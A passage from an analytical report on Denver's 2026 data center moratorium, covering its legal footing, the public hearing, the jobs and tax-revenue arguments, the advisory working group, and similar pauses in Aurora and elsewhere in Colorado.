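CoreSite could challenge a rule written only for data centers more easily than one for all large buildings, at least while any statutory vested right lasted. This is a problem for Denver, which intends to write rules specifically for data centers.

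Watson is therefore right that new rules could affect DE3, but "any of those new regulations" is too broad. The city can probably regulate how CoreSite runs the building, but it probably can't apply new siting or approval rules to it. Even new operating rules will apply only if the council writes them to cover existing data centers.

### The legal basis for a moratorium

Denver is a home-rule city, so its powers come from the Colorado constitution and its own charter. In purely local matters, its ordinances override conflicting state laws. Kevin Bommer, executive director of the Colorado Municipal League, told The Center Square that zoning and land use in home-rule cities are matters of "local and municipal concern." The league represents cities, so it has an interest in that view, but Colorado courts have long treated zoning as mainly a local matter.

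Even in a home-rule city, state law prevails over a conflicting local law if the subject concerns the state as well as the city. In 2013, voters in Fort Collins, another home-rule city, approved a five-year moratorium on hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas. The Colorado Supreme Court struck it down in 2016 because it conflicted with the state's oil and gas law.

Colorado had no comparable law on data centers when Denver acted. If lawmakers pass one in 2027, a developer could use the Fort Collins decision to challenge a long moratorium or a ban. The outcome would depend partly on how much authority the new law left to cities.

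The most relevant Colorado decision on planning moratoriums is *Droste v. Board of County Commissioners* (2007). Pitkin County had imposed a ten-month moratorium on development applications while it worked on its land-use plans. The Drostes, who owned land there, argued that a state statute limited temporary county regulations to six months. The Colorado Supreme Court sided with the county, finding that a different statute, the Local Government Land Use Control Enabling Act, allowed the longer moratorium.

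That act covers home-rule cities as well as counties, so *Droste* supports Denver's position. Denver can also rely on its charter powers in a way that Pitkin County couldn't. However, the court approved a ten-month moratorium, so the decision doesn't automatically justify Denver's full twelve-month term or any extension.

A city can have the power to impose a moratorium and still owe money to landowners. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court considered how this applies to moratoriums.

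The agency, which regulates land use around Lake Tahoe in California and Nevada, had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land for 32 months while it prepared a regional plan. Landowners argued that they had lost all economic use of their property during that time and that the agency therefore automatically owed them compensation. The Court disagreed, 6 to 3. The majority reasoned that a temporary ban doesn't make land worthless, because the land regains its value when the ban ends. It also worried that if every pause required payment, officials would either rush their planning or give it up.

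Under the Court's ruling, a moratorium can still require compensation. Judges must consider the circumstances of each case, including the economic harm, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the nature of the government's action. The majority added that a moratorium lasting more than a year might deserve "special skepticism," although it accepted the 32 months at Lake Tahoe.

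Denver's moratorium is much milder than that one. It lasts a year, and owners can still use industrial land for a warehouse, a factory or anything else the zoning allows. CoreSite would have the most obvious claim because it bought its site for data centers, but it can finish its first building, and a one-year pause would hardly harm the two it doesn't plan to start for years. A developer who had bought land for a data center and was ready to apply in May 2026 would have a stronger claim, but it would still be hard to win.

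Press accounts from May through August mention no lawsuit against the moratorium. The Metro Denver Economic Development Corporation, a business group, called the moratorium the wrong tool but did not dispute the city's legal authority. CoreSite said it would support the working group where possible by providing accurate information about data centers.

The legal risk would increase if the council extended the pause, especially if it did so repeatedly or made little progress on the rules. An extension would take the moratorium past the one-year mark in *Tahoe-Sierra*, and a court would probably ask why the city needed more time.

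## The public hearing and the council's vote (May 18, 2026)

Nearly 60 people signed up to speak before the council's final vote, many of them neighbors of DE3. The council heard more than two hours of testimony, much of it about health and water, Denver7 reported. The moratorium would not stop DE3, the building the neighbors were complaining about. The council passed it unanimously, though some members doubted a study group would lead to anything.

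The GES Coalition had held a press conference at 3 p.m. outside the City and County Building to release a platform called "Make the Moratorium Mean Something." The coalition's announcement, *Residents and Community Groups to Hold Press Conference* (2026), listed "labor partners" among the participants but did not name a union. The union representatives whom reporters quoted from the hearing supported data centers.

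### Binding rules or a ban

The coalition's main fear was that the year would end with a report and no law. "That year must not become a lobbyist waiting room," it said in a statement quoted in Mile High CRE's *City Council Enacts Moratorium on Data Center Development*. It had also drafted a letter for supporters to send to council members, Action Network's *Ensure the Data Center Moratorium Protects the People*. Its demands included:

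- no new large data centers in neighborhoods that already have heavy pollution, including Globeville and Elyria-Swansea
- special review and public hearings for data centers, instead of approval by right
- Tier 4 Final generators, with running times published as they happen, automatic shutdown if the emissions controls fail, and fines and limits on expansion for violations
- no tax breaks, discounted utility deals or other public subsidies
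- continuing oversight by residents once the rules are in force, with public reporting, enforcement authority and consequences for violations

Several of these resemble the Good Neighbor Proposal that residents had sent CoreSite in February. That proposal was for a contract that CoreSite could decline to sign, whereas an ordinance would bind every developer.

The letter doesn't define a "large" data center. If Denver borrowed the 20 MW figure from Xcel's proposed tariff and applied it to computing power, a building the size of DE3 wouldn't count as large.

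The coalition also wanted no "loopholes" during the year for phased projects, permit amendments, utility agreements or "energization" (connecting a building to live power). The moratorium covers phased projects and permit amendments, at least where a project still needs a zoning permit or site plan. It doesn't cover utility agreements or energization, because it restricts only the city's own approvals. A developer could spend the year negotiating with Xcel and be ready to apply when the moratorium ended.

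Other speakers wanted more than the coalition's letter asked for. Jesus Loaiza urged the council to skip the moratorium and ban data centers, saying that "a pause is not enough." Alessandra Chavira, a community activist, told Denver7 that the best outcome would be for CoreSite's DE3 building to shut down and be used for something that benefits the neighborhood. Legally, these requests are very different, because the council could try to keep out data centers that nobody has started, but closing DE3 would mean acting against an owner who already has permits and a nearly finished building.

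### The business groups and CoreSite

Daniel Riley, a vice president of the Metro Denver Economic Development Corporation, made the main business case against the measure. Riley accepted that energy, water and community engagement were "legitimate policy questions" but said "a blanket moratorium on an entire industry" was the wrong way to answer them. According to The Gazette, Riley also called the measure a troubling precedent for how Denver deals with businesses and offered "a better path forward," which the newspaper doesn't describe.

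*Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), a Seattle Times opinion article about that city's later moratorium, makes a similar argument in more detail. It accepts the Seattle council's concerns but argues that each has a targeted remedy, such as electricity rates designed for data centers. It adds that data centers create demand for new kinds of energy storage, which could later help the grid use more wind and solar power.

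This argument depends on targeted remedies that didn't exist yet in Denver. The state's Public Utilities Commission was still considering Xcel's tariff, and the city's zoning code had no data center rules. Without a pause, a developer could have applied under the old code while the city wrote a new one, and staff would have had to approve a project that complied.

However, there was little sign that anyone was about to do so. The proposals that prompted Seattle's moratorium would together have drawn power equal to nearly a third of that city's average load. Denver officials knew of no planned projects except CoreSite's later buildings, which the company doesn't expect before 2030. The pause was therefore mostly a precaution, and it probably cost the city little investment that was ready to go ahead. The EDC was worried about its effect on companies that hadn't yet considered Denver, which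 is harder to judge.

A speaker whom Government Technology described only as a resident said the moratorium could discourage businesses from coming. Councilman Paul Kashmann, one of the sponsors, responded during the council's comments that Denver was "definitely no longer open for unregulated businesses" that posed a real threat to the community's health and welfare. That is a fair answer if the city soon writes clear rules that companies can plan around, but it would be weaker if the pause dragged on without them.

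The Downtown Denver Partnership, which represents downtown businesses, registered as neutral, but its vice president of external affairs, Britt Diehl, came closer to supporting the moratorium. Diehl called "pausing to understand impacts before writing regulation" the reasonable approach. The two business organizations therefore disagreed about whether the one-year pause was reasonable.

CoreSite told Denver7 that the moratorium was about future development rather than CoreSite, and that dozens of companies operated the nearly 50 data centers in the metropolitan area (Westword cites a directory, Data Center Map, that lists 47). The moratorium did apply to the whole industry, but much of the testimony was about CoreSite's building, as were the council members' apologies.

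The company also said the working group would establish any new regulations, but the group can only recommend them, and the council decides which to adopt. The coalition drew the same distinction when it asked for law instead of "vague recommendations."

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Union representatives, who had helped defeat the compromise data center bill at the Capitol a week earlier, again argued at the hearing that data centers provide jobs. Julian Aguilar, assistant business manager of the electricians' union IBEW Local 68, said "this data center" could last at least ten years, providing "ten years of wages and benefits for our members." Sergio Cordova of Denver Pipefitters Local 208 said that data centers also need maintenance, retrofits and expansions long after they open, and that this work sustains apprenticeships for younger people.

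A large data center can employ thousands of construction workers, according to Vilonen and colleagues, but those jobs end when the building is finished. The permanent staff is much smaller, at about 43 workers per 100 MW of capacity in one study they cite. At that rate, a building of DE3's size would employ about eight people.

CoreSite expects to hire about 20 people at DE3, well above that average. This may be because even a small data center needs people on duty day and night, so its staff doesn't shrink in proportion to its power, and because a colocation company has many customers to look after.

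A rough calculation shows why the unions care so much about construction. The city projected an average of 175 construction jobs a day for CoreSite's campus. If 175 people worked for two years, they would do as much work as 20 permanent employees do in 17.5 years. A steady series of new data centers could therefore matter far more to a pipefitter than the number of people who run them, though the number of permanent jobs is more useful to a resident looking for long-term work nearby.

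Cordova makes a good point about maintenance, because a count of permanent employees can leave out contractors who replace cooling equipment or rewire a floor. But the moratorium doesn't stop that kind of work at existing data centers, or the remaining work on DE3. Aguilar's ten years would make more sense for the whole campus, but a one-year pause wouldn't necessarily delay its later buildings.

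The jobs argument is therefore weak against a one-year moratorium, but it would be much stronger against a permanent ban, which would end new construction and leave the unions only upgrade work at Denver's existing data centers. Strict new rules could also reduce construction if developers built elsewhere instead, though rules requiring cleaner generators or different cooling might create some work for the same trades.

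Permanent data center jobs tend to pay well. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, data center employees earn about twice as much as the average private-sector worker, Vilonen and colleagues report. Mayor Mike Johnston's office had good reason to cite "high-paying jobs" in its February announcement, which The Center Square quoted. Hamilton Nickoloff, the council candidate who told The Denver Gazette that month that data centers bring "limited jobs," was also right, because the buildings have few permanent jobs.

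### The Parker rebate and local tax revenue

Three months after Denver's vote, commissioners in Douglas County, south of the city, unanimously approved a tax rebate for a data center that Flexential, a colocation company, is developing in Parker. The rebate is worth an estimated $19 million over 35 years, and the data center is expected to bring 16 jobs (Melito, 2026, *Douglas County approves $19M tax rebate for Parker data center*). That is nearly $1.2 million per job, or about $34,000 per job per year.

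Other recent tax breaks look even more expensive by that measure, and the one CoreSite sought from Denver looks cheap:

| Project | Value of the tax break | Permanent jobs expected | Tax break per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Montgomery County, Missouri | $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion over 25 years | About 300 | $5.3 million to $7.3 million |
| Vantage, Storey County, Nevada | $19.3 million | About 10 | $1.9 million |
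| Flexential, Parker, Colorado | $19 million over 35 years | 16 | $1.2 million |
| CoreSite, Denver (withdrawn) | Up to $9 million over 15 years | Up to 75 | $120,000 |

The Google figures come from KBIA's *Montgomery County approves a tax incentive package for Google data center* (2026), and the Vantage figures from the Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development's *Data center plans to invest $254 million and generate $76 million* (2024). CoreSite's 75 jobs depended on all three buildings. If the company had built only DE3, hired 20 people and still collected the full $9 million, each job would have cost $450,000.

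Cost per job is a harsh test, though, because governments don't offer these deals mainly for the jobs. In Nevada, a data center company that meets wage and investment requirements can qualify for a ten-year abatement by employing just 10 state residents full time, according to the Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development (2026). A Douglas County memo on similar rebates describes eligible businesses as those that create jobs or make capital improvements. A company can therefore qualify by installing expensive equipment, even if it hires few people.

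Data centers attract local governments because of the taxes on their equipment. Parker's rebate applies to business personal property tax, which companies pay on things like servers and machinery. Flexential would get back part of the tax on its own equipment, so, as with the failed state tax break, the county loses revenue only if the company would have built there anyway. CoreSite built DE3 without a rebate, but that doesn't show whether Flexential would build without one.

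Flexential (2026) highlights on its website a Denver Gazette editorial that defends the project on other grounds. According to the company's summary, the editorial board praises the closed-loop liquid cooling and how Flexential is paying for its power infrastructure, and calls Douglas County's approach an example for other communities. Those features may make the data center better for its neighbors, but they don't show that it needed a rebate.

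Evidence from elsewhere suggests that a local government can benefit financially from data centers even after giving tax breaks. Vantage's Nevada project should generate $76 million in new tax revenue over ten years, about four times the value of its abatements. In Missouri, local bodies should receive between $1.05 billion and $1.42 billion from Google in place of ordinary taxes, with more than half going to one school district. *Google tax deals pour millions into Wasco County* (Peterson, 2026) reports that officials in the Oregon county are considering putting as much as $15 million of their Google money into an endowment. Most of these figures are projections, and the Nevada one comes from the agency that granted the tax break.

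State governments may do worse. Virginia's legislative audit commission found that the state got back 48 cents in revenue for every dollar it gave up through its data center exemption, compared with 41 cents for its average incentive. The 48 cents covers only the state's share, and much of the gain goes to local governments through property taxes. Vilonen and colleagues report that data center revenue has lowered tax rates for residents of Loudoun County, but that other Virginia localities collect far less because they cut their equipment tax rates to attract the industry.

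For Denver, this makes revenue a better argument than jobs. CoreSite gets no city rebate, so Denver keeps all the local tax it collects from DE3. The city had projected more than $200 million over 20 years from the full campus, or about $10 million a year. That is about 5 percent of the $200 million budget gap the city faced in early 2026, and it depends on two buildings that may never be built. The people who spoke at the hearing live beside the generators, but the revenue would go to the whole city.

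### What council members said

Several council members said they regretted that the city had allowed DE3. Council President Amanda Sandoval apologized to the people of Globeville and Elyria-Swansea for not stopping it when CoreSite asked for the tax rebate in 2024. She called this "a misstep in thinking about what was being brought to us by the administration," which put some of the responsibility on the mayor's staff, who had negotiated the deal.

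Voting down the rebate would not have stopped the building, but the council could have passed a moratorium in 2024. It learned of the campus's power and water needs that August, about seven months before city staff apparently approved the site plan. In 2026, the city took less than three months to go from announcing a moratorium to enforcing one. At that pace, the council could have frozen CoreSite's application and written rules before DE3 had its approvals. That is a better reason for Sandoval's apology than the ones she gave.

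Councilwoman Sarah Parady, who criticized the rebate in 2024, raised health concerns at the hearing. After learning about the possible effects, she said, "I just don't see how we can even consider allowing this." Taken literally, that is an argument for a ban, but she voted for the moratorium along with everyone else.

Councilman Kevin Flynn focused more on how the zoning code had fallen behind. He said Denver had had data centers for decades, but the technology and the resources they needed had "accelerated at almost a superhuman pace." He found it hard to picture what they would be like in ten years. His point also applies to Denver's next rules. A rule tied to one kind of chip or cooling system could soon be out of date, while limits on a building's noise or water use should last longer.

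The city planned to convene a group of residents, experts and industry representatives to recommend rules, but some council members would have preferred immediate action. Councilwoman Flor Alvidrez doubted that the plan would work. She said she had seen the administration use task forces "over and over again" and that the approach "hasn't ever worked out." She voted yes because, she said, the least the council could do was make sure nobody built more data centers in the meantime.

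## The working group: members, schedule and disputes (May to December 2026)

In May, the council expected to assemble its working group within weeks, but Mayor Mike Johnston and the council didn't announce the members until October 7, 139 days into the 365-day moratorium. The group is due to make recommendations by May 2027, and the council plans to take up new rules that summer. But the moratorium ends on May 21, so the city will probably have to extend it or accept applications under the old code in the meantime.

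### The 26 seats

The plan in May, as Government Technology reported it, divided the seats this way:

| Members | Seats |
|---|---|
| Community members | 7 |
| City departments (ex officio) | 7 |
| City council | 3 |
| Advocacy groups | 3 |
| Utilities | 2 |
| Unions | 2 |
| Industry | 1 |
| Subject matter expert | 1 |
| Total | 26 |

An ex officio member sits on a body because of the job they hold. Under common rules of procedure, ex officio members can vote unless the body's own rules bar them from voting, though people often take the term to mean "non-voting." It is unclear whether Denver meant its seven employees to vote.

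Whether the city employees vote or only advise could decide a close vote. If they only advise, 19 people vote, and the community members and advocates outnumber everyone else 10 to 9. If they vote, city staff and council members together also have 10 seats, and the six held by the utilities, unions, industry and expert could decide the result. These counts assume that each side votes together, which it may not. Facilitated groups also often work by consensus.

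By August, the city's description of the group had changed somewhat. Denver7 reported that it would have more than 20 members, including at least seven from the community, and would draw on fields including academia, health care and air quality. The May plan had only one expert seat. The change matters to GES residents because their main complaint about DE3 is diesel exhaust, and a single expert in, for example, cooling systems might have known little about asthma.

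*Denver names data center advisory group amid moratorium* (Booth and Lenz, 2026) puts the final number of members at 26 and describes them as "citizens and experts." The total matches the May plan, but the description doesn't fit well with that plan's seven city employees. The city may have kept the original mix of seats, or it may have given more seats to outsiders and had its staff assist as non-members.

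It is also unclear whether anyone from GES or CoreSite is among the 26 members. In a letter it drafted for Action Network, the GES Coalition had asked for "strong community representation," especially from places where companies were proposing or building data centers. The city's announced rule required only that community members live in Denver, so none of the seven has to live near a data center. A GES organization might instead have received one of the advocacy seats. Councilman Darrell Watson, who represents the area and sponsored the moratorium, would be an obvious choice for a council seat.

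Under the May plan, CoreSite would have had to compete with the rest of the industry for one seat. After the vote, the company told Denver7 that it looked forward to "observing the work of the task force" and supplying accurate information, which suggests it didn't expect to be a member. CoreSite has a financial stake in rules that could apply to its second and third buildings. It also knows more than anyone else about how DE3 will run, so the group will need to hear from it even if it has no seat.

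### How the city chose the members

The city put $400,000 toward running the process from its Climate Protection Fund, which gets its money from a sales tax voters approved in 2020. It hired Group 14 Engineering, which advises on energy use in buildings, and Civic Consulting Collaborative. The two firms are to jointly facilitate the group's work and the wider public engagement, according to Mile High CRE.

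People could apply to join the working group from August 21 to September 4. The city said it was holding a public call "to ensure equity and transparency," and Councilwoman Serena Gonzales-Gutierrez, a sponsor of the moratorium, called it a clear step toward "equitable opportunity for community participation." But two weeks is a short time to apply, particularly for people who don't follow city government.

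On September 1, three days before it closed, nearly 50 people walked from a community center in Elyria-Swansea to DE3. Inter-Neighborhood Cooperation, a federation of Denver neighborhood groups, had already organized 14 such walks. Bucket List Community News reports that those walks had drawn more than 450 people over the past year, and that participants in this one wanted the city's process to include the people who live closest to data centers. Harmony Cummings, who directs the community center, said it was the first walk Watson had attended.

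One local, whom the article calls only Gilbert, said that 10 percent of people in the area use ventilators or CPAP machines, which keep a sleeper's airway open. The article gives no source for that figure. Gilbert asked what would happen to these people if the electricity system became overloaded. Having close neighbors in the group could help bring up such concerns, since an engineer might discuss the same risk only in terms of transformers and reserve capacity.

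Not everyone on the walk wanted better rules. "We don't need ventilation," one resident said. "We need a ban."

The group can consider a ban. Johnston told Denver7 that he wanted it to ask whether Denver wants data centers at all and, if so, how many, what kind and in which neighborhoods. Other accounts describe a narrower, more technical assignment. News From The States reports that the ordinance created the group to study subjects such as noise, air pollution, energy use and zoning. Govly's *Your Weekly Denver City Council Wrap-Up* (2026), a summary of a council update, says the group will help develop policies, zoning rules and building codes that conserve resources and protect vulnerable communities.

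In the same interview, Johnston said residents kept raising concerns about water, electricity costs and noise. He didn't mention exhaust from backup generators, but he had promised in the August announcement to protect the city's air, so the omission may mean little.

### Objections from the GES Coalition

Alfonso Espino, the coalition's organizer, told Denver7 in August that it was "really shameful" how long the city was taking to set up the group. Johnston answered that the work deserved time because "we don't want to rush into a solution that the residents don't want."

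The dates partly support Espino. The moratorium had been in force for 92 days before the city accepted its first application. The city then took applications and chose the members in only 47 days, finishing more than three weeks ahead of its end-of-October target. Johnston's reason justifies those 47 days better than the 92 before them, because the sponsors were already hiring a facilitator when the council voted in May and could probably have invited applications at the same time.

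For GES, the main drawback of the delay is that DE3 may well be running before the group recommends anything. CoreSite can't get permits for its other two buildings while the moratorium lasts, so the delay doesn't help it build them sooner. Neighbors who want no more data centers might prefer a slow group, as long as the council keeps extending the moratorium until the group finishes.

Espino also objected to how the city was choosing members. The coalition had submitted a list that included environmental and community advocates, as well as academics who knew about data centers and utilities. Espino said the city then wavered between picking members directly and picking them from a pool of applicants. Either way, the mayor's office, council members and "a couple of other folks" would choose the members, which in Espino's view made it "a very politicized working group."

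An open call widens the pool of applicants but doesn't change who chooses from it. Elected officials appoint many advisory bodies, but the officials appointing this one disagree about the issue it has to consider. In February, Councilman Paul Kashmann, another sponsor, said in Mile High CRE that his view still differed from the mayor's and that he wanted to see whether rules would make more data centers possible at all. Officials on either side could therefore use the appointments to favor their own position. Involving both the mayor's office and the council makes it harder for one side to fill the group with allies, but it doesn't guarantee a seat for anyone the coalition trusts.

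The city could have reserved seats for people living within a certain distance of a data center, or chosen the community members by lottery from the applicants. A lottery would have addressed the complaint about hand-picking most directly, but with only seven seats, it could easily have left out GES.

Espino said the process felt like "a dog and pony show" and that some neighbors expected it to take pressure off the city, do nothing about DE3 and end in recommendations "that they don't have to take." Councilwoman Flor Alvidrez had expressed similar doubts about task forces before voting for the moratorium.

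Espino hoped the group would start with DE3 instead of limiting itself to future buildings. The group can't undo DE3's approval, but it can recommend operating rules for existing data centers, and Watson says he wants such rules. If the group leaves existing buildings out, Espino's prediction about DE3 will probably come true.

### How a recommendation becomes law

Espino is right that the recommendations don't bind the city. Only the council can pass an ordinance, and it can adopt, weaken, strengthen or ignore the group's proposals. That would be true however the city had chosen the members.

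A change to Denver's zoning code normally starts with city staff, who draft the text and release it for comment. The Planning Board, an appointed body, then holds a hearing and advises the council. The bill goes through the council as the moratorium did, with another public hearing before the final vote. The mayor can veto the bill, and nine of the 13 council members can override the veto. Changes to other city codes follow somewhat different procedures, so a package covering zoning, energy and noise might become several bills.

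The three council members in the group can introduce its proposals themselves and explain to colleagues why the group rejected the alternatives. They would need four more votes for a majority of the council.

### The calendar

Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* gives the timetable that the city announced in August. Combined with the dates since then, it looks like this:

| Date | Event | Days since the moratorium began |
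|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2026 | Moratorium begins | 0 |
| August 21 | Applications for the group open | 92 |
| September 4 | Applications close | 106 |
| October 7 | City announces the 26 members | 139 |
| By May 2027 | Group makes its recommendations | About 345 to 365 |
| May 21, 2027 | Moratorium ends | 365 |
| Summer 2027 | Council takes up a package of rules | After the end |

The city planned meetings, small neighborhood gatherings and other outreach for the rest of 2026 and into 2027. There appears to be no public record that the working group had met by early December, although it may have. Colorado's open meetings law covers advisory bodies that local governments formally create, so the public should be able to attend the group's meetings. As of December 5, 167 days of the one-year moratorium remained.

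The city does not plan to have new rules in law by May 21, and even a fast working group would have trouble meeting that date. The council took 48 days to move the moratorium from committee approval to a final vote, and that bill only paused applications. If new rules moved as quickly, a committee would have to approve them by about the end of March. That would leave less than six months from the day the city named the group for it to finish its work and for staff to write the code and take it to the Planning Board.

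If the moratorium expired before new rules took effect, data centers would again be a use by right in the industrial districts where the zoning code allows them. The gap might last only a few months, but a developer could use it to apply under the old rules. Colorado's vested rights statute generally requires a local government to judge a site specific development plan by the rules in force when the developer applied. The statute may not cover plans that Denver staff approve without a hearing, but a developer could argue that it covers them.

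CoreSite would have a particular reason to try, because applying in the summer of 2027 might let it keep the old rules for its second and third buildings, which it doesn't plan to start for years. The company hasn't said it would do this, but the possibility alone gives the council a reason not to leave a gap.

### Extending the moratorium

City leaders announced in August that the mayor's office and the council sponsors agreed the deadline "should be extended if necessary," Mile High CRE reported. Johnston told Denver7 that the city could extend the moratorium, "dramatically restrict" new data centers or allow no more.

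An extension looks likely given the timetable. It would also be the easiest of Johnston's options for the council to agree on, because members who want strict rules and members who want a ban could both vote for it, as they did for the moratorium in May.

Asked whether rules could realistically be in place before 2028, Johnston said it was "very possible." Rules adopted at the end of 2027 would meet that timeline but come more than seven months after the moratorium expires. Extending the moratorium until then would bring its total length to about 19 months. The city would find it easier to defend a shorter extension tied to a scheduled vote, especially if the group had met regularly and published its work.

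The council can't wait until the last minute to decide whether to extend the moratorium, because an extension would require an ordinance and probably another public hearing. If the bill moved at the pace of the original, it would have to clear a committee around the end of March, perhaps weeks before the working group makes its recommendations. Council members may therefore have to decide how much more time the group needs without knowing what it will propose.

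More time would let Denver check its draft against any law from the state's 2027 session before voting. But not all council members think the city should wait for the state. At the May hearing, Councilwoman Diana Romero Campbell was glad Denver was acting before the state, according to News From The States.

Council member Sarah Parady, who had spoken strongly against data centers at the hearing, resigned over the summer. The council set a special election for November 3 to fill her seat until the term ends in July 2027. The other members' terms and Johnston's also end that month, after city elections in the spring.

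If the group reports in May, the current council will have about two months to pass the proposals. That might be enough if staff start drafting before the group finishes. If the vote is delayed past July, newly elected members who had no part in the moratorium could help decide what replaces it.

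## Other local pauses in Colorado and the United States (June to December 2026)

By the end of November, at least 18 Colorado cities and towns had passed data center moratoriums, according to the Colorado Municipal League. The league represents municipalities, so its count leaves out counties, some of which acted before Denver. Here are five of the state's pauses, including Denver's:

| Government | Start | Planned length | Status in early December 2026 |
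|---|---|---|---|
| Logan County | Before mid-February 2026 | — | Lifted in February, after the county adopted rules |
| Larimer County | January 27 | About seven months, to August 25 | Past its planned end date |
| Denver | May 21 | One year | In force |
| Jefferson County | Approved by early July | 10 months | Probably in force |
| Aurora | Passed November 23 | About 10 months, to September 2027 | In force |

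Larimer County stopped taking data center applications 13 days before its public hearing, where the commissioners extended the pause to August. Nobody had applied to build a data center on the unincorporated land that the county regulates, so the pause was a precaution, as Denver's mostly was. Developers had no time to file applications while Larimer officials debated the pause, but they had 87 days to do so in Denver.

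Logan County, in northeastern Colorado, ended its pause the way Denver hopes to. It adopted rules for data centers, battery storage and large solar projects, then started taking applications again, according to the Pagosa Daily Post. County officials expected a proposal for a data center that could be worth $15 billion, on land where farmers now mostly grow winter wheat.

Some governments have stopped work without a moratorium. Weld County, north of Denver, has repeatedly issued stop-work orders against Global AI for unauthorized construction near Windsor, Axios reports. The data center proposed there could become Colorado's largest. A stop-work order can be issued only when a developer has broken the rules, so it would not have helped DE3's neighbors, who were objecting to a building that complied with them.

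### Colorado Springs

Colorado Springs kept considering a data center while it worked out its conditions. Raeden, a California development firm, wants to turn a former Intel microchip plant on Garden of the Gods Road into a 50 MW data center called Project Taurus. That is nearly three times DE3's computing capacity, though the 50 MW may include power for cooling.

Many people opposed the proposal. About 180 people crowded into two sessions of a community meeting on April 7 and dozens more waited outside, so the organizers had to plan a larger meeting, according to Axios' *Revolt over data center points to rising resistance in Colorado Springs* (2026). Construction Reporter's *Project Taurus Data Center in Colorado Springs Moves Forward Despite Complaints* reports that opponents have complained about heat, pollution, and low-frequency sound, which some say can cause vertigo.

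In mid-August, Colorado Springs issued requirements for developers to pay for infrastructure, save water and limit noise. Axios reported then that the city could approve its first data center in September. Colorado Springs had its conditions ready within about four months of the crowded meeting, without a moratorium, while Denver took longer than that to name its working group. However, officials in Colorado Springs have to write the conditions while a developer waits for an answer, which can make it harder to ask whether they want the data center at all.

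### Aurora and the Trident data center

Aurora, Denver's large eastern neighbor, refused a moratorium in August and again in October, then passed one in November after a dispute over a single project.

Aurora already regulated data centers more closely than Denver. Its code allowed them in industrial districts, airport districts and areas that mix offices with industry. In some other mixed-use areas, a developer needed a public hearing and the council's approval. At Councilmember Amy Wiles's listening session in early summer, Aurora Water's general manager, Marshall Brown, said the city's standards effectively ruled out data centers that depend heavily on evaporative cooling. A building with cooling towers like DE3's might therefore have had trouble getting approved there.

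Brown also said that Aurora's nine data centers used 0.3 percent of the city's water, according to Axios' *Aurora mulls data center limits* (2026). Some of the roughly 80 people at the session had concerns that water standards wouldn't address. Paige Dayton, 20, said people that age were out of work or unsure how to enter industries where AI was taking over. Dayton argued that without new data centers, "AI couldn't expand."

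On August 10, the council considered two resolutions. Wiles proposed a pause on new applications along with tighter limits on where data centers could go. Councilmember Curtis Gardner proposed writing rules without a pause. Council members split evenly on Wiles's resolution, and Mayor Mike Coffman broke the tie by voting against it. The council passed Gardner's instead, 7 to 4.

Denver7 describes Wiles's pause as a six-month moratorium, but Sentinel Colorado, a local news outlet, says it was indefinite and that a separate six-month proposal came off the agenda at the start of the meeting. Sentinel Colorado's account seems more likely, since it explains how a reporter could have confused the two.

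Coffman said he preferred Gardner's resolution because of its 30-day timeline, although it gave the city manager 35 days to propose the rules. Some opponents of Wiles's resolution said data centers were important to the city's revenue. City Manager Jason Batchelor put that revenue at more than $24 million, but it is unclear how many years the figure covers.

Gardner's resolution called for a ban on evaporative cooling, and for buffers and minimum distances in certain areas. The cooling ban mostly put into law what Brown said the city's standards already did. The new rules wouldn't apply to projects already in the development process, of which the city had counted five in June. Wiles said the results would "favor large business over community concerns" in Kiowa County Press' *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers*.

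Vantage Data Centers, a developer, proposed Trident, a project with two two-story buildings totaling about 860,000 square feet on 108 acres in northeast Aurora, according to Baxtel's *Vantage*. By comparison, CoreSite's whole Denver campus would have about 600,000 square feet on 13.6 acres. Vantage planned the first building for 2028, and its site plan was still in city review in October.

Residents expressed their anger to the council in late September. One told members that they too would retire one day, and added, "I certainly hope you're not betrayed by developers and government officials" (Harford, 2026, *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents*).

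By October 5, Mayor Coffman, who had cast the deciding vote against a pause, wanted to stop Trident "regardless of the litigation risk" (Harford, 2026, *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project*). Aurora did face that risk, because Vantage could have argued that Colorado's vested rights law protected Trident from a later moratorium. But the city hadn't yet approved Trident's site plan, which left it in a much better position than Denver was in with DE3.

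Aurora Mayor Coffman called a special meeting on an indefinite moratorium, then canceled it. Harford's *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes* (2026) quotes him as saying passage was "unlikely" without the support of certain members. A few days later, the Trident side asked Aurora to hold off on both the moratorium and the new rules while it looked for another site (Harford, *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium*, 2026).

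The request may have given reluctant members a reason to wait. On October 26, the council rejected the moratorium while residents called out "shame." One of them, Gary Zimmerman, told the members, "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us" (Harford, 2026, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*). Coffman, whose single vote had been enough to defeat a pause in August, supported this one.

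Vantage was looking for another site, but "no decision has been made to relocate the project," said Mark Freeman, apparently speaking for the developer. Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026) still quoted that statement on November 18.

In Aurora, a ban on tax incentives for data centers moved forward while another attempt at a moratorium failed, according to Harford (2026) in *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*. Councilmember Alison Coombs pointed out that the council already voted on every sales and use tax incentive. A ban would still send developers a clearer signal than case-by-case votes, but a later council could repeal it.

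On November 23, Aurora's council finally passed a moratorium through September 2027. Harford (2026), in *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*, quotes Coffman as grateful "that the nightmare is over with and that you prevailed." The next day, Focal News' *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026) relayed a 9News report that Vantage had withdrawn its proposal.

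The moratorium can't fully explain Vantage's withdrawal, because the search for another site had started at least a month before the vote. The protests probably mattered more. *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations* (Harford, 2026) reports that Vantage gave up the site because of concerns about nearby neighborhoods. But the protests also made the moratorium more likely, so the two causes are hard to separate.

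Microsoft is going ahead with a data center in Aurora, according to that headline. Aurora's moratorium, like Denver's, has therefore not stopped every project that a company was already pursuing.

### Did Denver's pause push projects into the suburbs?

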